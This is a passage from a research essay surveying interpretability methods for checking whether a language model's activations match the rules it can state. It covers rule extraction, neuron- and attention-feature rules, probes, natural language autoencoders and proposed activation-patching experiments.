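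A person with the printed rule therefore can't work out the label of a new text without access to the model's activations. A reader must be able to apply a statement of a rule to an input, so the scorecard is not yet a statement. It is closer to a summary of what the classifier does after interpreting the text, and that interpretation is still hidden.

Gao and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second, much smaller model that predicts the variables from the text. It predicted all 16 correctly for only 18.4% of inputs. Yet when the rules used its predictions, their average fidelity was 91.1%, higher than with the classifier's real variables. The small model's errors tended to push the score toward the label the classifier had chosen. Rules can have high fidelity even when they use the wrong internal states, so high fidelity is weak evidence that a rule describes how the classifier works.

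Gao and colleagues got better evidence by deleting words. For each text, they found the variable that contributed most to the rule's score and deleted the words that had switched it on. On toxicity, this moved the classifier's own score in the predicted direction 59.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% when they deleted the same number of random words. Across the six tasks, the average advantage over random deletion was about 12 percentage points. But deleting words changes many variables at once, so the researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of any one of them.

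J-Miner would also miss some of the rules that matter most in a search for articulation gaps. It ignores where in the text a variable came on, so it can't express "the words are in alphabetical order" unless a single variable already represents that. If the rule is "contains 'lizard' or a digit, but not both", each condition alone may not help predict the label. A variable for "lizard" would then score zero in step 3, and J-Miner would probably discard it.

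### Rules from neurons and attention features

A method that reads deeper states can sometimes find such combinations. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from individual neurons, each of which is one number in a layer's activations. For each neuron, it looks for the threshold that best separates one class of inputs from the others. It keeps the best neurons and turns them into conditions such as "neuron 12 is above its threshold". The rule for a class is a list of combinations of these conditions, and an input fits the rule if it meets every condition in at least one combination. A decision-tree program then shortens the rule.

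On one small benchmark, the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is high. An ordinary decision-tree program given only the inputs and the network's labels had a fidelity of 53%, about the same as guessing. The rules from neurons had a fidelity of 90.3%, because the network had already combined the two features by the layer that the method reads. Internal access clearly helped here, although two older methods that also read the network's internals did slightly better, one of them with much longer rules.

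Geng and colleagues also extracted rules from a language model, a version of DistilBERT with 66 million weights that sorts tweets into four emotions. The rules were correct for 80.58% of tweets and the model for 80.59%. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. If the rules and the model never erred on the same tweet, they would agree on only about 61% of tweets.

To make the rules readable, the researchers masked words and noted which ones switched a condition off. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness responded to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". A keyword list made this way identified sad tweets better than a standard emotion dictionary, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.499 out of 1. Translating the rules into keywords probably lost much of what the neurons detect.

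*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) works out rules from the model's weights instead of fitting them to its labels. Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one position to another. The researchers broke the attention output of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated which pairs of earlier features would switch each one on.

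Some of the resulting rules are simple patterns, such as "'If' appears earlier and the current word is 'then'". A few depend on counts, such as how often "games" has appeared. Others have exceptions. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it. Someone who looked only at texts where this feature is active would probably miss the exception, for the same reason that Wason's participants missed the true rule. To confirm that such exceptions are real, Friedman and colleagues added copies of the suppressing word to the start of texts and found that each copy made the feature less active.

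About 100 of the simple patterns were enough to describe most features well, though they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was inactive. Each rule also described a single feature inside the model, so these rules are at most parts of a classification rule.

| | What the method reads | Form of the rules | What the rules had to predict |
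|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Words that the activations suggest, over ten layers | A scorecard, or up to five variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" | A language model's labels on new texts |
| Geng and colleagues | Individual neurons in one layer | Alternative combinations of neurons, translated into keywords | The labels of small networks, and the correct labels of tweets |
| Friedman and colleagues | Attention features and the weights between them | Word patterns, exceptions and counts | Whether a feature is active |

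None of the three studies asked a classifier to state its own rule, so they can't show whether the classifier could have stated the extracted rule.

### Probes that do better than the model's own answers

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with its answers in words. For each request to an AI assistant, they asked whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. For "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?", the answer to all three is no.

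They trained a probe for each question on 1,600 labeled requests, using the activations from just before the model starts its reply. They also put the three definitions and four worked examples in a prompt and had the model classify the requests in words. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 920 new requests:

| Question | Probe | Model's answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
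| Needs calculation or reasoning | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something in the world | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

Three other models showed the same pattern, with joint accuracy of 92–95% for the probes and 54–69% for the answers in words.

This gap concerns labels rather than rules, so it is not an articulation gap. Both the probe and the model had to label each request, but the model had the definitions in its prompt and was not asked to work out or state a rule. Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the information when it chooses a tool, so there is no evidence that its behavior follows the three definitions.

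Much of the probe's accuracy may also come from its training examples rather than from knowledge already in the model. Some of the definitions are conventions, such as counting "Find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing even if the user means to book one. A probe can learn such conventions from 1,600 examples, while the model had only four. The researchers also trained classifiers on the wording of the requests alone, and the best of these got all three labels right 86.0% of the time. Training on labeled requests can therefore account for up to 18 of the 26 percentage points between the probe and the model's own answers.

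The remaining 8 points may reflect something in the activations that is hard to get from the wording. A separate test on 220 requests with misleading words supports this. One such request was a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer. The probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the best text classifier. But the activations could be a better summary of the text, which any classifier could use. To show that the model relies on this information, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

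### Information that the model encodes but does not use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) has terms for this difference. It calls a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if a probe can decode it but the response doesn't depend on it.

The researchers placed 16 or 25 common words at random on a line or grid, which they never described to the models. They showed the models a long walk from neighbor to neighbor for the grids, such as "city, wing, apple", and many pairs of neighbors for the lines. As the text grew longer, the activations for neighboring words generally became more alike, until the models had encoded the layout, with distances between activations roughly matching distances on the line or grid.

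The four open models in the study reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbor when it was part of their own unfinished reply. When the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it at the start of their reply, they struggled, even though their activations reflected the map at least as well as in the first condition.

In another task, the prompt gave a few pairs of words that followed a rule on the map, such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the smaller grid, the open models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so their main difficulty was using the map, not working out the rule. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids. Current models may do better.

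An articulation gap could arise in the same way. The state that makes a model answer "True" right after a string may have no effect a few dozen tokens later, when the model is describing its rule. Lepori and colleagues did not test this, but their results show that a representation can affect one response but not another, even when both need the same information.

### Sentences from activations

A more direct approach is to train a model to describe activations in English. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which do this with two altered copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short phrases. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². In three Claude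 models, the estimates captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that this training wrongly rewards identifying a state rather than explaining what it does. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, which identifies the state, so the second claim, which explains what the state does, could be false without making the reconstructor's estimate worse.

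An experiment by the Anthropic researchers partly supports this. They deleted individual claims about the input from the descriptions and measured how much worse the estimates became. Deleting true claims worsened the estimates more than deleting false ones, but false claims close to the truth also helped, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The researchers did not test the disputed claims, which are about what the model was doing.

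The Anthropic researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. In one case, the description of an activation in the middle of a poem mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a test shows that a state affects the output, but say it may not show whether the state is a belief, an instruction or something else. They also object that independent checks are hardest to find in the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals.

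The same problem would affect a classifier's rule. Given the description "a string with a numeral, which makes it True", the first half alone could be enough to produce an accurate estimate of the activation. The verbalizer, a language model that learned to write descriptions from summaries of texts, could have guessed the second half. Šekrst and Geld propose testing each claim as in the poem example. If editing the claim does not change the estimated activation, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two estimates to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

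### Changing the state behind the labels and the statement

The remaining step is to apply this kind of intervention to the labels and the stated rule together. Loo and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's labels and stated rules came from a common representation, but they could not examine its activations. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to test this idea on Llama 3 with the same colored shapes. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

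For rules about strings, the test could work as follows. Prompt A contains labeled examples of "contains a digit", and prompt B contains labeled examples of "contains a comma". The researcher runs the model on B and records its activations at the end of the examples. She then runs it on A twice, once with a new string to label and once with a question about the rule, each time replacing the activations at the end of the examples with the ones from B. Since this point comes before the string or question, the inserted activations can be exactly the same in both runs.

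| Labels after the change | Stated rule after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the comma rule | Comma rule | The same state affects both |
| Follow the comma rule | Unchanged | The state affects the labels, and the statement has another source |
| Unchanged | Comma rule | The state affects only the statement |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The state has no effect here, or the model has another route to the answer |

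The new strings must include some that only the digit rule labels True and some that only the other rule labels True. Copying the activations should change the label of "lamp river 4 song bird" from True to False, and that of "lamp river, stone song bird" from False to True. If the copied activations only made the model more likely to answer "True", only the second label would change. As a control, the researcher can copy activations from another prompt that follows the digit rule. This should change neither the labels nor the statement.

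The second row of the table would be the most interesting result, because it would locate a state that controls the labels but doesn't affect the model's description of them. However, prompt A still contains the examples for the digit rule, so the model might answer the question by reading them again. The comma rule should also be one the model can normally state. Otherwise, the change might affect the part of the model that writes the statement without producing a recognizable rule.

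A fine-tuned classifier avoids the problem of examples in the prompt but creates another. Its rule is in the weights, and its activations for a particular string may represent only that the string contains a digit. Switching off those activations would change the string's label, but there is no reason for this to change the model's general description of its rule. A researcher would have to change the weights instead. Atkinson and colleagues did something similar for preferences by switching off parts of an adapter and comparing the effects on choices and reports. For classification, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on different rules, swap the same small group of weights between them, and check whether each copy's labels and stated rule both switch to the other rule.
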